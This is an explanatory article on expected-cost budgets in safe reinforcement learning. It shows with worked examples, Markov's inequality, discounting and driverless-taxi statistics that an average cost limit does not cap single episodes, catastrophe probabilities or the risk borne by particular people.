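# Expected-cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning: what they promise and how they are misread

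## What an expected-cost budget says

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which rises when the system does something its designers count as unsafe. The aim is to earn a high reward while limiting the cost. Researchers have worked on versions of this for robots, self-driving cars, medical treatment and language models.

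The usual way to specify how much cost is acceptable is to set a budget for the average. The average total cost over all the runs a system could produce, weighted by how likely each run is, must not exceed a set number, which many papers call d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces this formulation to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It is still in common use. For example, *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses it as the basic definition of the problem.

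### Episodes, policies and costs

An *episode* is one complete run of the system, such as one delivery trip or one answered prompt. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the trained system chooses its actions. Each step $t$ of an episode has a cost $c_t$, which is zero when nothing unsafe happens. The sum of these costs over the episode is its *realised cost*, $C = c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots$. The *expected cost* of a policy is the average of $C$ over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their likelihood, and the *budget* $d$ is the upper limit on this average.

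Much of the literature uses one family of simulated tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of robot simulations from OpenAI, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it. In the navigation tasks, a robot heads for one goal after another and should avoid hazards (circles on the floor that it should not enter), fragile vases, pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. In the velocity tasks, the robot runs, and exceeding a speed threshold is a violation. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each violation at a step adds 1 to the cost, and the customary budget is 25. Over a full-length episode, that budget equals 0.025 per step, or a violation on one step in forty.

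The cost counts steps spent in violation, so a robot that stays inside a hazard for 25 steps accumulates the same total as one that clips 25 separate vases. The scoring differs slightly between versions. Ray and colleagues scored a step 1 if anything unsafe happened, whatever the source. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe the navigation cost in Safety-Gymnasium as the sum of the violation types active at that step, so one step can cost more than 1.

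A cost of 1 also doesn't indicate how bad the violation was. Ray and colleagues defended adding up costs by arguing that equal sums typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the expected total equates infrequent severe events with frequent mild ones. The disagreement is partly about the cost function, because the sum can reflect differences in severity only if the individual costs do, as they would if designers scored a collision with a person at 10,000 and a scraped vase at 1.

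Experimenters chose the number 25. Ray and colleagues call the threshold a hyperparameter, a setting that a person picks by hand, and they left it out of the simulated environments because they regard it as the system designer's decision. They then used 25 in all their constrained experiments, for a simple rolling robot and a four-legged one, on sparse and crowded floors. Ji and colleagues report results against the same figure. A benchmark result "within budget" is therefore relative to a convention that nobody derived from a judgement about tolerable harm.

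### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own budget. With a single cost the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

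where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R(\pi)$ its expected total reward (the expected *return*) and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost. Training looks for the policy with the highest return among all those whose expected cost fits the budget.

The inequality $J_C(\pi) \le d$ limits a policy's expected cost. A single episode, such as one delivery trip, has only a realised cost, so it can neither satisfy nor violate the inequality. Where designers combine several kinds of violation into one cost, as Ray and colleagues did, a policy can also offset more violations of one kind with fewer of another. For example, a policy that touches fewer vases can collide with gremlins more often and still stay within the budget.

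The same setup applies to language models. In Safe RLHF, a method that Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, people compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and developers train a separate model to predict each kind of judgement. An episode is one answered prompt, the helpfulness score is the reward, and the harmfulness score is the cost. Training then maximises helpfulness while limiting the expected harmfulness of the responses, a constraint that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states formally. The cost here is a learned score rather than a count. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), assume costs between 0 and 1 and stress that their theorems depend on costs not being negative. A learned score can be negative unless developers impose a minimum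 of zero, and negative scores for very harmless answers can offset harmful answers in the average.

### Why the field chose an average

The older alternative to a budget is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing. They add that a fixed penalty does not address violations during training. With a budget, the designer states the desired outcome and leaves the trade-off to the algorithm. Critics reply that someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there produces an unsafe system just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues accept that costs need specifying, but answer that developers can learn them from human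 data, as they already do with rewards. Safe RLHF later learned costs this way.

That explains the budget but not the average. For the average the reason is mostly mathematical convenience. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of the form to its having the same structure as the reward objective. Both are expected sums over steps, and expected sums combine in the simplest possible way: for any price $\lambda$ on cost,

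$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

Once the Lagrange multiplier on the cost is fixed, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a slightly different reward, and any standard algorithm applies.

The *Lagrangian method* uses this directly. It alternates between improving the policy with the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed and updating the multiplier by the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\lambda$ never drops below zero. The multiplier rises while the average cost is over budget and falls when it is under. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the public announcement of the first benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The fine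 goes up until the car meets the collision rate its designers chose.

A limit on each separate episode would be harder to optimise for than a limit on the average. Under a cap of 25 violations per episode, the 26th violation breaks the limit and the 25th does not. The right penalty for a violation therefore depends on how much cost the episode has already accumulated, and the algorithm has to track that total. Under a limit on the average, every violation carries the same penalty whenever it occurs. For small problems with known probabilities, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can also find the best policy exactly under an average limit, because reward and cost are both linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there.

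The Lagrangian update uses only the gap between average cost and budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with the same average cost therefore get the same correction, however differently their costs are spread over episodes. They add that with neural networks the method does not guarantee that even the average will meet the budget, so the finished policy may miss the target set in training.

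### What the word "expected" averages over

Written out in full, the expected cost is

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\,s_0 \sim \rho_0,\; a_t \sim \pi,\; s_{t+1} \sim P}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big],$$

and the small print under the $\mathbb{E}$ lists three sources of chance.

The symbol $\rho_0$ stands for the *start distribution*, which is how often each starting situation occurs in the episodes being averaged. Safety Gym rearranges the obstacles at random before each episode, so the average covers both easy and hard layouts. If 90% of a delivery robot's trips start on quiet mornings and cost 5 on average, and the other 10% start on market days and cost 150 on average, the expected cost is 19.5. The policy is within a budget of 25, even though market-day trips average six times that budget.

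The expectation also averages over the policy's own randomness, $a_t \sim \pi$. Suppose the robot can take a slow route with cost 0 or a fast route with cost 100, and the fast one earns more reward. Under a budget of 25, the best policy takes the fast route with probability 1/4. Its expected cost is exactly 25, although each trip costs either 0 or 100. Kushwaha and colleagues recount Altman's result that the best policy for a constrained problem may have to choose at random, because a mixture of actions can meet the budget exactly when a fixed choice would exceed it or leave some of it unused.

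Last, the environment's transitions are random, $s_{t+1} \sim P$, so the same start and actions can lead to different outcomes. In the goal tasks, for example, when the agent reaches one goal, the next appears in an unpredictable place.

Papers do not always average over all three sources of randomness. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses deterministic policies, so its expectation covers the starting state and the random disturbances along the way. Tetteh and Fleming test each finished policy by its average action, which removes the policy's randomness even if the training objective included it. A policy's expected cost can differ with and without that randomness, so a claim that it meets its budget should specify which cost is meant.

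Before any of this averaging, the cost is summed over steps, and papers differ in how they compute that sum. Much of the theory uses a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, to shrink later costs, so that a violation at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* uses discounted cost in its main definition, but notes that many tasks set their threshold on the plain, undiscounted total and warns that limit and cost must be on the same scale. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value that Tetteh and Fleming use in training, a steady 0.025 violations per step over 1,000 steps gives a plain total of 25 and a discounted total of about 2.5. Applying the familiar limit of 25 to the discounted total would therefore allow roughly ten times as many violations, if they were evenly spread. Tetteh and Fleming train on discounted costs and evaluate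 on plain totals.

### Three mistaken readings

Some of the field's vocabulary can make an expected-cost budget seem to promise more than it does. Kushwaha and colleagues write $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ for the set of policies whose average cost is within the budget. A figure caption in *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for this kind of training, describes 25 as "the target cost value for a safe policy". Engineers in the field know that "safe" here refers only to average cost, but a regulator or customer may take it as any of three stronger promises.

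An expected-cost budget of 25 limits the average cost per episode, and it is a misreading to treat it as a cap on every episode. Vignola and colleagues write in their definition of safety that the constraint is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d", where a trajectory is an episode. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, 90 episodes out of 100 cost nothing and the other ten cost 100 each, so the average is 10, which is within budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, objects that a policy can satisfy its budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe actions, which is unacceptable where one bad manoeuvre is enough to cause a failure. For language models, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) likewise argues that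 the expected-cost constraint is often inadequate when the rare, very costly cases are the ones that matter.

An expected-cost budget is a bound on the probability of catastrophe only if the designers give cost 1 to a catastrophe and 0 to everything else, and a catastrophe can happen at most once per episode. The expected cost then equals the probability of catastrophe, and a sensible budget would be something like 0.0001. Readers who interpret the benchmark's budget of 25 this way are mistaken, because it limits the average number of violations and counts trivial and grave violations together. Policies with the same expected cost can therefore have very different chances of a disaster.

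An expected-cost budget does not limit the harm to any one person, because $J_C(\pi)$ does not depend on who bears the cost. Suppose a delivery robot cuts the same corner on every trip, with an average cost of 5 per trip. The expected cost is the same whether the harm falls on a different pedestrian each time or always on the woman who runs the kiosk there. Risk analysts distinguish collective risk, the expected harm summed over everyone exposed, from individual risk, the probability of harm to one given person. An expected-cost budget is closer to a limit on collective risk, but it counts cost per episode, so the total harm also grows with the number of trips the robot makes.

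## Working out what a budget implies for a single episode

An expected-cost budget limits single episodes, though less strictly than a cap on every episode would. If costs are never negative, episodes that cost many times the budget must be rare, and a short calculation shows how rare.

### How rare an expensive episode must be

Pick any cost level $t$ above zero. *Markov's inequality* limits the exceedance probability, the chance that an episode's realised cost reaches that level:

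$$P(C \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{t} \;\le\; \frac{d}{t}.$$

The proof takes two lines. Let $\mathbf{1}\{C \ge t\}$ be 1 for an episode that costs $t$ or more and 0 for any other episode. Then

$$C \;\ge\; t \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C \ge t\},$$
$$\mathbb{E}[C] \;\ge\; t \cdot P(C \ge t).$$

The first line holds because the right-hand side is $t$ when the episode's cost is at least $t$ and zero otherwise, and $C$ is never negative. Averaging both sides gives the second line, and dividing by $t$ gives the inequality.

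With a budget of 25, at most 25% of episodes can cost 100 or more, at most 10% can cost 250 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000 or more. In general, at most one episode in $k$ can cost $k$ times the budget or more. For the same reason, at most a tenth of a population can earn ten times the average income or more, provided nobody's income is negative.

For a threshold equal to the budget, the bound is 25/25, or 100%, so it restricts nothing. A policy that costs 26 in 96% of its episodes and nothing in the rest averages 24.96, so it meets a budget of 25 even though nearly every episode exceeds 25. The only share of episodes over 25 that the budget rules out is 100%.

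Three policies show how much room the bound leaves. Each has an average cost of 20, comfortably inside a budget of 25.

| Policy | Cost of an episode | Average | Episodes with any cost | Episodes over 25 | Episodes at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 20 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100 in 20% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| C | 1,000 in 2% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 20 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

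If the average cost is 20, then by Markov's inequality at most 20% of episodes can cost 100 or more, and exactly 20% of B's do. At most 2% can cost 1,000 or more, and exactly 2% of C's do. Because B and C reach these limits, no bound that uses only the average could be lower. In the 1,000-step benchmark tasks, where each unsafe step costs 1, the robot would be in violation at every step of C's bad episodes.

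Which of the three is safest depends on what the cost counts. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that an expected-cost limit allows violations in every episode, as long as the total stays under the threshold. Policy A is an example. If each unit of cost is a collision with a pedestrian, A is the worst of the three, because no trip is free of collisions. If each unit is a scraped vase, A is a nuisance and C is the bigger concern. All three have the same average cost, but a measure such as CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes, distinguishes them.

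Chebyshev's inequality can give a tighter bound than Markov's because it uses the standard deviation as well as the average. The chance that an episode's cost is at least $a$ away from the average is at most the squared standard deviation divided by $a^2$. If a policy averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10, at most 1.6% of its episodes can cost 100 or more, compared with 20% under Markov's inequality. Policies B and C have standard deviations of 40 and 140, so reporting the standard deviation alongside the average would distinguish them from A.

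### Cases where the average is enough

The budget limits the probability of a catastrophe if the cost is 1 for an episode that contains one and 0 otherwise. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this cost to write a chance constraint, which requires that an unsafe episode occur with at most a stated probability. The constraint still limits an average, but the cost is assigned to the whole episode rather than to its steps.

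Training on such a cost is difficult. Mestres and colleagues, who trained a humanoid robot and a small drone, report that it tends to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. The robot gets one number per episode, and that number is usually the same. Standard algorithms also need a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the policy. Chen and colleagues report that for a long time there was no ready expression for the gradient of this probability, and they derived one.

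Most developers therefore attach costs to steps, and a count of unsafe steps also gives a probability bound if the budget is small enough. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Markov's inequality with $t = 1$ gives

$$P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N],$$

so the chance of any unsafe step is at most the expected number of them. Wachi and colleagues prove the same result from Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The result is useful only when the expected number is below 1. A budget of 25 unsafe steps implies nothing about the chance of having one, whereas a budget of 0.01 guarantees that at least 99% of episodes have none.

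*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) states the result in terms of time spent in safe states. For at least 99% of 1,000-step episodes to be safe throughout, it is enough for the policy to be in a safe state on 99.999% of steps on average. Being safe on 99% of steps does not guarantee this, because such a policy averages ten unsafe steps per episode, and every episode could contain some.

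This way of getting a probability bound can be wasteful. The exact relation is

$$P(N \ge 1) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{\mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]},$$

where the denominator is the average number of unsafe steps in those episodes that have any. If a robot that enters a hazard typically takes 50 steps to get out, a budget of 0.01 unsafe steps forces such episodes down to one in 5,000, although the designer asked only for one in 100. The robot gives up reward for safety that nobody requested. Chen and colleagues bound the loss. The best return under the tightened step budget is never above the best return under a direct limit on the probability, and it falls short by at most about $\lambda\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability of an unsafe episode, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the tightened problem, which measures how much return the constraint costs at the margin. Their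 result assumes a class of policies rich enough to represent any behaviour. The loss should be small for strict requirements, though $\lambda$ itself depends on $\delta$ and can be large where safety is hard to achieve.

If costs are never negative, a budget of zero on the average cost admits the same policies as a ban on any cost in any episode. When the average is zero, Markov's inequality gives $P(C \ge t) \le 0$ for every positive $t$, so the cost is zero *almost surely*, meaning in every episode except a set with probability zero. This result requires the true expectation to be zero, which a test run with no recorded cost does not establish.

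The average is also a good guide to single episodes when each episode's cost is the sum of many small, independent contributions. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has a 2% chance of a violation, independent of the other steps. The average is 20, as for policies A, B and C, but fewer than one episode in ten million would reach a total of 50. Real violations are rarely independent, because a robot stuck in a hazard on one step is likely to be there on the next.

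Something similar holds for systems that run continuously, where researchers limit the average cost per step over time. If a run keeps returning to the same situations, its own average settles at the expected one, so a limit on the expectation also limits each run's average. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares the two requirements and finds them equivalent for certain classes of problem, but different for many nontrivial ones. They differ, for example, if chance sends the system early on into one of two conditions that it never leaves. Half the runs could then stay far over the limit forever while the expected average remains within it.

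### Negative costs and discounting

Markov's inequality doesn't apply if costs can be negative, as they can when a language model's cost is a learned score. Suppose a policy's cost is −10 in nine episodes out of ten and +100 in the tenth. The average is only 1 because the negative costs offset most of the large one. Dividing that average by 100 would imply that at most 1% of episodes reach a cost of 100, but 10% do.

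If the cost has a known floor, the inequality is easy to repair. When $C$ is never below $-m$, the shifted cost $C + m$ is never negative, and so

$$P(C \ge t) \le \frac{d + m}{t + m}.$$

In the example, $m$ is 10 and the bound is 11/110, or 10%, which is exact. Without a floor on episode cost, the average doesn't limit how often bad episodes occur.

Negative costs can be deliberate. In an episode of $n$ steps, Mestres and colleagues assign a cost of $1 - \delta/n$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/n$ to each safe step, and set the budget to zero. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps, the total cost is $N - \delta$, so the constraint means that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, a policy that meets the constraint has no unsafe steps in at least 99% of episodes. A reader who saw only the zero budget and assumed non-negative costs would wrongly conclude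 that violations never happen.

Discounting weakens the inequality less visibly, because the inequality still holds but now applies to the discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 500 counts as $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. A policy that commits one violation per episode, always at step 500, therefore has an expected discounted cost of about 0.0066. It satisfies a discounted budget of 0.01, which looks like a 1% limit on the chance of a violation, even though every episode contains one.

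A valid bound on the chance of a violation under a discounted budget $d$ has to specify a time. If each violation has a cost of 1 before discounting, the chance of a violation at or before step $k$ is at most $d/\gamma^k$. Paternain and colleagues use this bound to guarantee safety up to a chosen step. To make 99% of episodes safe through step 500 with $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted budget has to be about 0.000066 rather than 0.01. The bound weakens after that step, and by step 1,000 it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

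Mestres and colleagues work out what happens if a developer discounts the costs but leaves the allowance per step unchanged. Under their formula, for an episode of 500 steps, an intended 1% limit on unsafe episodes becomes about 30% when $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 1.3% when $\gamma = 0.999$. They discount anyway because it worked better in their experiments, and they give the smaller allowance that would restore the original limit.

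Paternain and colleagues also describe a more intuitive way to think about discounting, in which the length of the episode is random. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance that the episode ends after each step. Such episodes last 100 steps on average, and only about one in 150 reaches step 500. A discounted budget therefore limits the expected total cost over these short runs. If the deployed robot always runs for the full 1,000 steps, costs late in the run hardly count toward the budget.

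### A small chance over many episodes

Suppose now that the probability for a single episode is known and small. Most systems run far more than one. If each episode goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ episodes goes wrong is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Each episode under Policy C has a 2% chance of costing 1,000. Over 100 episodes, the chance of at least one such episode is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. The chance passes 50% at 35 episodes. A policy with a 2.5% chance per episode of costing 1,000 would use the whole budget of 25, and its chance of at least one such episode would reach 92% over 100 episodes.

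The formula also converts a limit on risk over a whole deployment into a limit per trip. If an operator plans 10,000 trips and wants at most a 1% chance of any disaster among them, the chance per trip must be at most about one in a million. An average cost of 20 or 25 doesn't usefully limit a risk that small unless the cost function assigns a disaster a very large cost.

This calculation assumes that episodes fail independently. If one cause, such as an icy morning, makes many trips fail together, the chance of at least one failure is lower than the formula gives, but the failures come in clusters. The expected number of bad episodes is still $np$, which for policy C is two in every hundred.

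### Why training can seek out uneven costs

Training can produce something closer to B or C than to A, because a policy can earn more reward by spreading costs unevenly.

The delivery robot in the earlier example uses up its average budget of 25 by taking a fast route with cost 100 on one trip in four and a safe route with cost 0 on the others. If the fast route has a return of 10 and the safe route a return of 1, the robot's expected return is 3.25 per trip, of which 2.5 comes from trips that cost four times the budget. Under a cap of 25 on each trip, the robot could take only the safe route, and its return would be 1.

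Suppose we add a middle route that costs exactly 25 on every trip and has a return of 3. It respects the cap on each trip, and many people would picture this behaviour on hearing of a budget of 25. Training under the average budget would still reject it, because a coin toss between the two extreme routes has the same average cost and an average return of 3.25. The middle route would win if its return were 3.5, but only because that return is higher, since training gives no credit for keeping the cost the same on every trip.

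A stricter budget makes high-cost trips rarer but does not reduce the cost of each one. With a budget of 5, the robot takes the fast route on one trip in twenty, and each of those trips still costs 100. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a stronger requirement, that the running cost never exceed the budget at any point in any episode, and shows how far a policy that meets an expected-cost budget can violate it. In one constructed problem, the best policy under an expected-cost budget $B$ reaches a cost of $2B$ with probability 1/4. In a variant, the policy reaches $B/(2\delta) + B$ with probability $\delta/2$, so the excess can be made arbitrarily large as its probability shrinks. For a budget of 25 and $\delta = 0.02$, that is a cost of 650 in one episode out of a hundred.

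#### What the Lagrangian method does with the two routes

With the multiplier at $\lambda$, the safe route scores 1 after the cost penalty and the fast route scores $10 - 100\lambda$, so the two are equal at $\lambda = 0.09$. Below 0.09, the best policy always takes the fast route, at a cost of 100 per trip. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) warns that reward can overpower the constraint in this way if the penalty is too weak. Above 0.09, the best policy always takes the safe route and leaves the budget unused.

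With the multiplier at exactly 0.09, every mixture scores the same, including the policy that always takes the fast route and exceeds the budget fourfold. So even the correct multiplier does not identify the correct policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, explains this flaw by comparing it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, any strategy does equally well, but only random play is safe once the opponent can adapt. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the best constrained policy.

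This can go wrong in a way that would not show up in a training log. Suppose each update finds the best policy for the current multiplier. While the policy takes the fast route, its cost is 75 over budget and the multiplier rises; while it takes the safe route, its cost is 25 under budget and the multiplier falls a third as fast. Training therefore spends about one update in four on the fast route, and the average cost over all updates is 25, exactly on budget. But each individual policy costs either 0 or 100, including the last one, which the developer might save. Neural networks change more gradually, so real swings are less extreme. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to update the multiplier after training and feeding it to the policy as an extra input. They prove that the system then samples its actions from the optimal policy. In the example, the deployed robot would keep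 alternating between the routes.

#### Whether to forbid randomness

An optimal policy needs little randomness. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that the number of constraints limits how much a policy has to randomise over any run. For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that an optimum needs at most one more deterministic policy than there are binding constraints (those that actually restrict it). With a single budget, that is at most two policies, as in the example of the two routes.

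Even so, randomness is "hard to sell" in many applications, according to the 2020 blog post, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation when chance decides how a customer or a road user is treated. But banning it cuts the return from 3.25 to 1 in the two-route example, and the post shows that in other problems the loss can be as large as the whole gap between the best and the worst policy. The post also shows that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems in general.

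Banning randomness would not prevent uneven costs either, because chance events in the environment can still make some episodes of a deterministic policy high-cost. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a rover choosing between two cave tunnels under an expected-cost limit of 5. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do wheel damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B is clear. Before the rover chooses, a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports on tunnel A. The expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8 if the report is "rocky" and falls to 2 if it is "clear". The two reports are equally likely, so entering tunnel A in both cases has an expected cost of 5, and this is the best policy under the limit. After a "rocky" report, the rover therefore enters tunnel A even though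 the expected damage now exceeds the limit and tunnel B is clear. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and attribute it to the formulation rather than to any particular algorithm.

They then tested how common this is. In a simplified version of the cave, a standard solver exceeded the cost limit of 5 in 51% of trials, with an average cost of 5.19. Their alternative requires that the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost stay within the limit at every point of the episode, not only at the start. It never exceeded the limit, but its return was 10 instead of 12. In a larger tunnel problem, the standard solver exceeded the limit in half the trials, with an average cost almost exactly on the limit. The alternative's loss of return varied between problems. On one rock-sampling task, the return fell only from 11.98 to 11.77, while the share of trials over the limit fell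 from 41% to none. On a smaller one, the return fell by more than a third. The alternative still constrains expected cost, so a rover that is unlucky with hidden rocks can end up over the limit.

Theorists have argued for decades about whether such behaviour is a defect. Bellman's principle of optimality holds that the rest of an optimal plan should still be optimal from any state the plan reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a constraint on expectations can produce a unique optimal policy that violates this principle, and that constraints on each separate run do not have this drawback. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) replies that the policy remains optimal from each state it reaches if the constraint can change along the way. In the cave, the limit would be 8 after a "rocky" report and 2 after a "clear" one.

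The reply is mathematically correct, but a safety reader should object that the allowance grows precisely when danger becomes more likely. This may be acceptable for wear on a fleet's wheels, because the operator pays for the total and does not care which rover it came from. It is much harder to justify for injuries, because the person in front of the robot on a bad day gets no benefit from the good days.

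Low costs from one starting state can offset high costs from another in the same way. In the blog post's example, a system starts in a left or a right state. Each start on the right earns a credit of 1, each move from left to right incurs a charge of 1, and the charges may not exceed the credits on average. When half of the episodes start on the right, every episode that starts on the left may make the move. When a quarter start on the right, only a third of those that start on the left may move, and when none start on the right, none may move. The best behaviour in the left state therefore depends on how often the system starts in the right state.

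## Finding out which people, prompts and conditions were averaged

Suppose a delivery company's robots cause 100 incidents a year, such as bumps and falls, in a town of 10,000 people. That averages 0.01 incidents per resident per year. If the robots make 100,000 trips a year, it also averages 0.001 incidents per trip, which would meet a budget of 0.001. A resident might misread either average as a limit on any one person's risk.

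Now suppose that half of the incidents happen at one blind corner and fall on the 50 people who live beside it. They suffer 50 incidents a year, an average of one each. The other 9,950 residents share the remaining 50, or about 0.005 each. Someone at the corner faces 100 times the town's average risk and about 200 times the risk of someone who lives elsewhere. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, each person at the corner has a 63% chance of at least one a year, compared with about 0.5% for everyone else. The averages per resident and per trip are the same as if the incidents were spread evenly across the town.

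The average per resident also depends on whom the company counts. If it divides the same 100 incidents among the surrounding county's 100,000 residents, the average falls to 0.001, although nobody is safer. To work out one person's risk from a per-trip budget, a reader needs to know how many trips pass that person and how often those trips cause an incident.

### How much a small group can bear

An average does put a limit on the harm to a group, provided costs are never negative. Let $w$ be the group's share of whatever was averaged, and let $G$ stand for the group. Then

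$$\mathbb{E}[C] = w\,\mathbb{E}[C \mid G] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[C \mid \text{not } G] \;\ge\; w\,\mathbb{E}[C \mid G],$$

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid G] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{w}.$$

An average puts a weaker limit on smaller groups. The people at the corner are 0.5% of the town, so the town's average of 0.01 allows them up to 2 incidents each a year, which is what they would have if all 100 incidents happened at the corner.

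A designer can protect the people at the corner by giving it its own budget, since a constrained Markov decision process can include several costs. To lower their risk to the town's average of 0.01 incidents a year each, the robots could cause only half an incident a year at the corner, or five per million trips. The company would have to record where each incident happens and know which corners need a budget, and its robots would probably lose some reward by slowing down or taking detours. Some regulators, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, already set separate limits on collective and individual risk.

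### A good average with uneven parts: driverless taxis

A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the overall figure.

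These are good results in all three cities with published percentages above, but the 68% figure does not match the result in any of them. It also depends on where Waymo drives, so moving miles from Phoenix to San Francisco would probably shrink the overall reduction even if the cars drove as well in each city as before. The percentages compare Waymo with human drivers, so they do not show in which city a resident is most likely to be in a Waymo crash.

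A crash rate per mile also does not distinguish passengers from pedestrians. Suppose that 5% of human drivers' crashes involve a pedestrian. If driverless cars cut all other crashes by 75%, total crashes would fall by 68% even if pedestrian crashes rose by 65%. The example is hypothetical, not a finding about Waymo, but it shows why pedestrians need the rate for those crashes.

### An average belongs to its start distribution

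The same reasoning applies to the situations in which episodes begin. Suppose a robot has an average cost of 200 in hard layouts, such as a crowded square, and 10 in easy ones. If 5% of its episodes start in hard layouts, the expected cost is

$$0.05 \times 200 + 0.95 \times 10 = 19.5,$$

which is within a budget of 25. If 15% do, the expected cost is

$$0.15 \times 200 + 0.85 \times 10 = 38.5,$$

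which is over it. The policy is the same in both cases and behaves identically in each layout. It meets the budget as long as fewer than about 7.9% of episodes start in hard layouts. The opening of one new shopping street could push the share above that.

The mix can also change which of two policies has the lower average cost. Suppose a second policy has a cost of 20 in easy layouts and 50 in hard ones. With 5% hard layouts, its average is 21.5, slightly higher than the first policy's 19.5. With 15%, its average is 24.5, which still meets the budget, while the first policy exceeds the budget by more than half. A developer who tested only at 5% would find both policies within budget and would probably choose whichever earned more reward.

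For a simulated benchmark, the start distribution is part of the code, so a reader can look up which layouts the simulator generates and how often. For a deployed system, it is a forecast, usually from past use. A reader can redo the calculation with a different forecast if the average cost for each kind of start is available. If only the overall average is available, the reader can still bound a group's average cost by dividing the budget by the group's share of episodes. For example, if hard layouts make up 5% of episodes, a budget of 25 allows them an average cost of up to 500.

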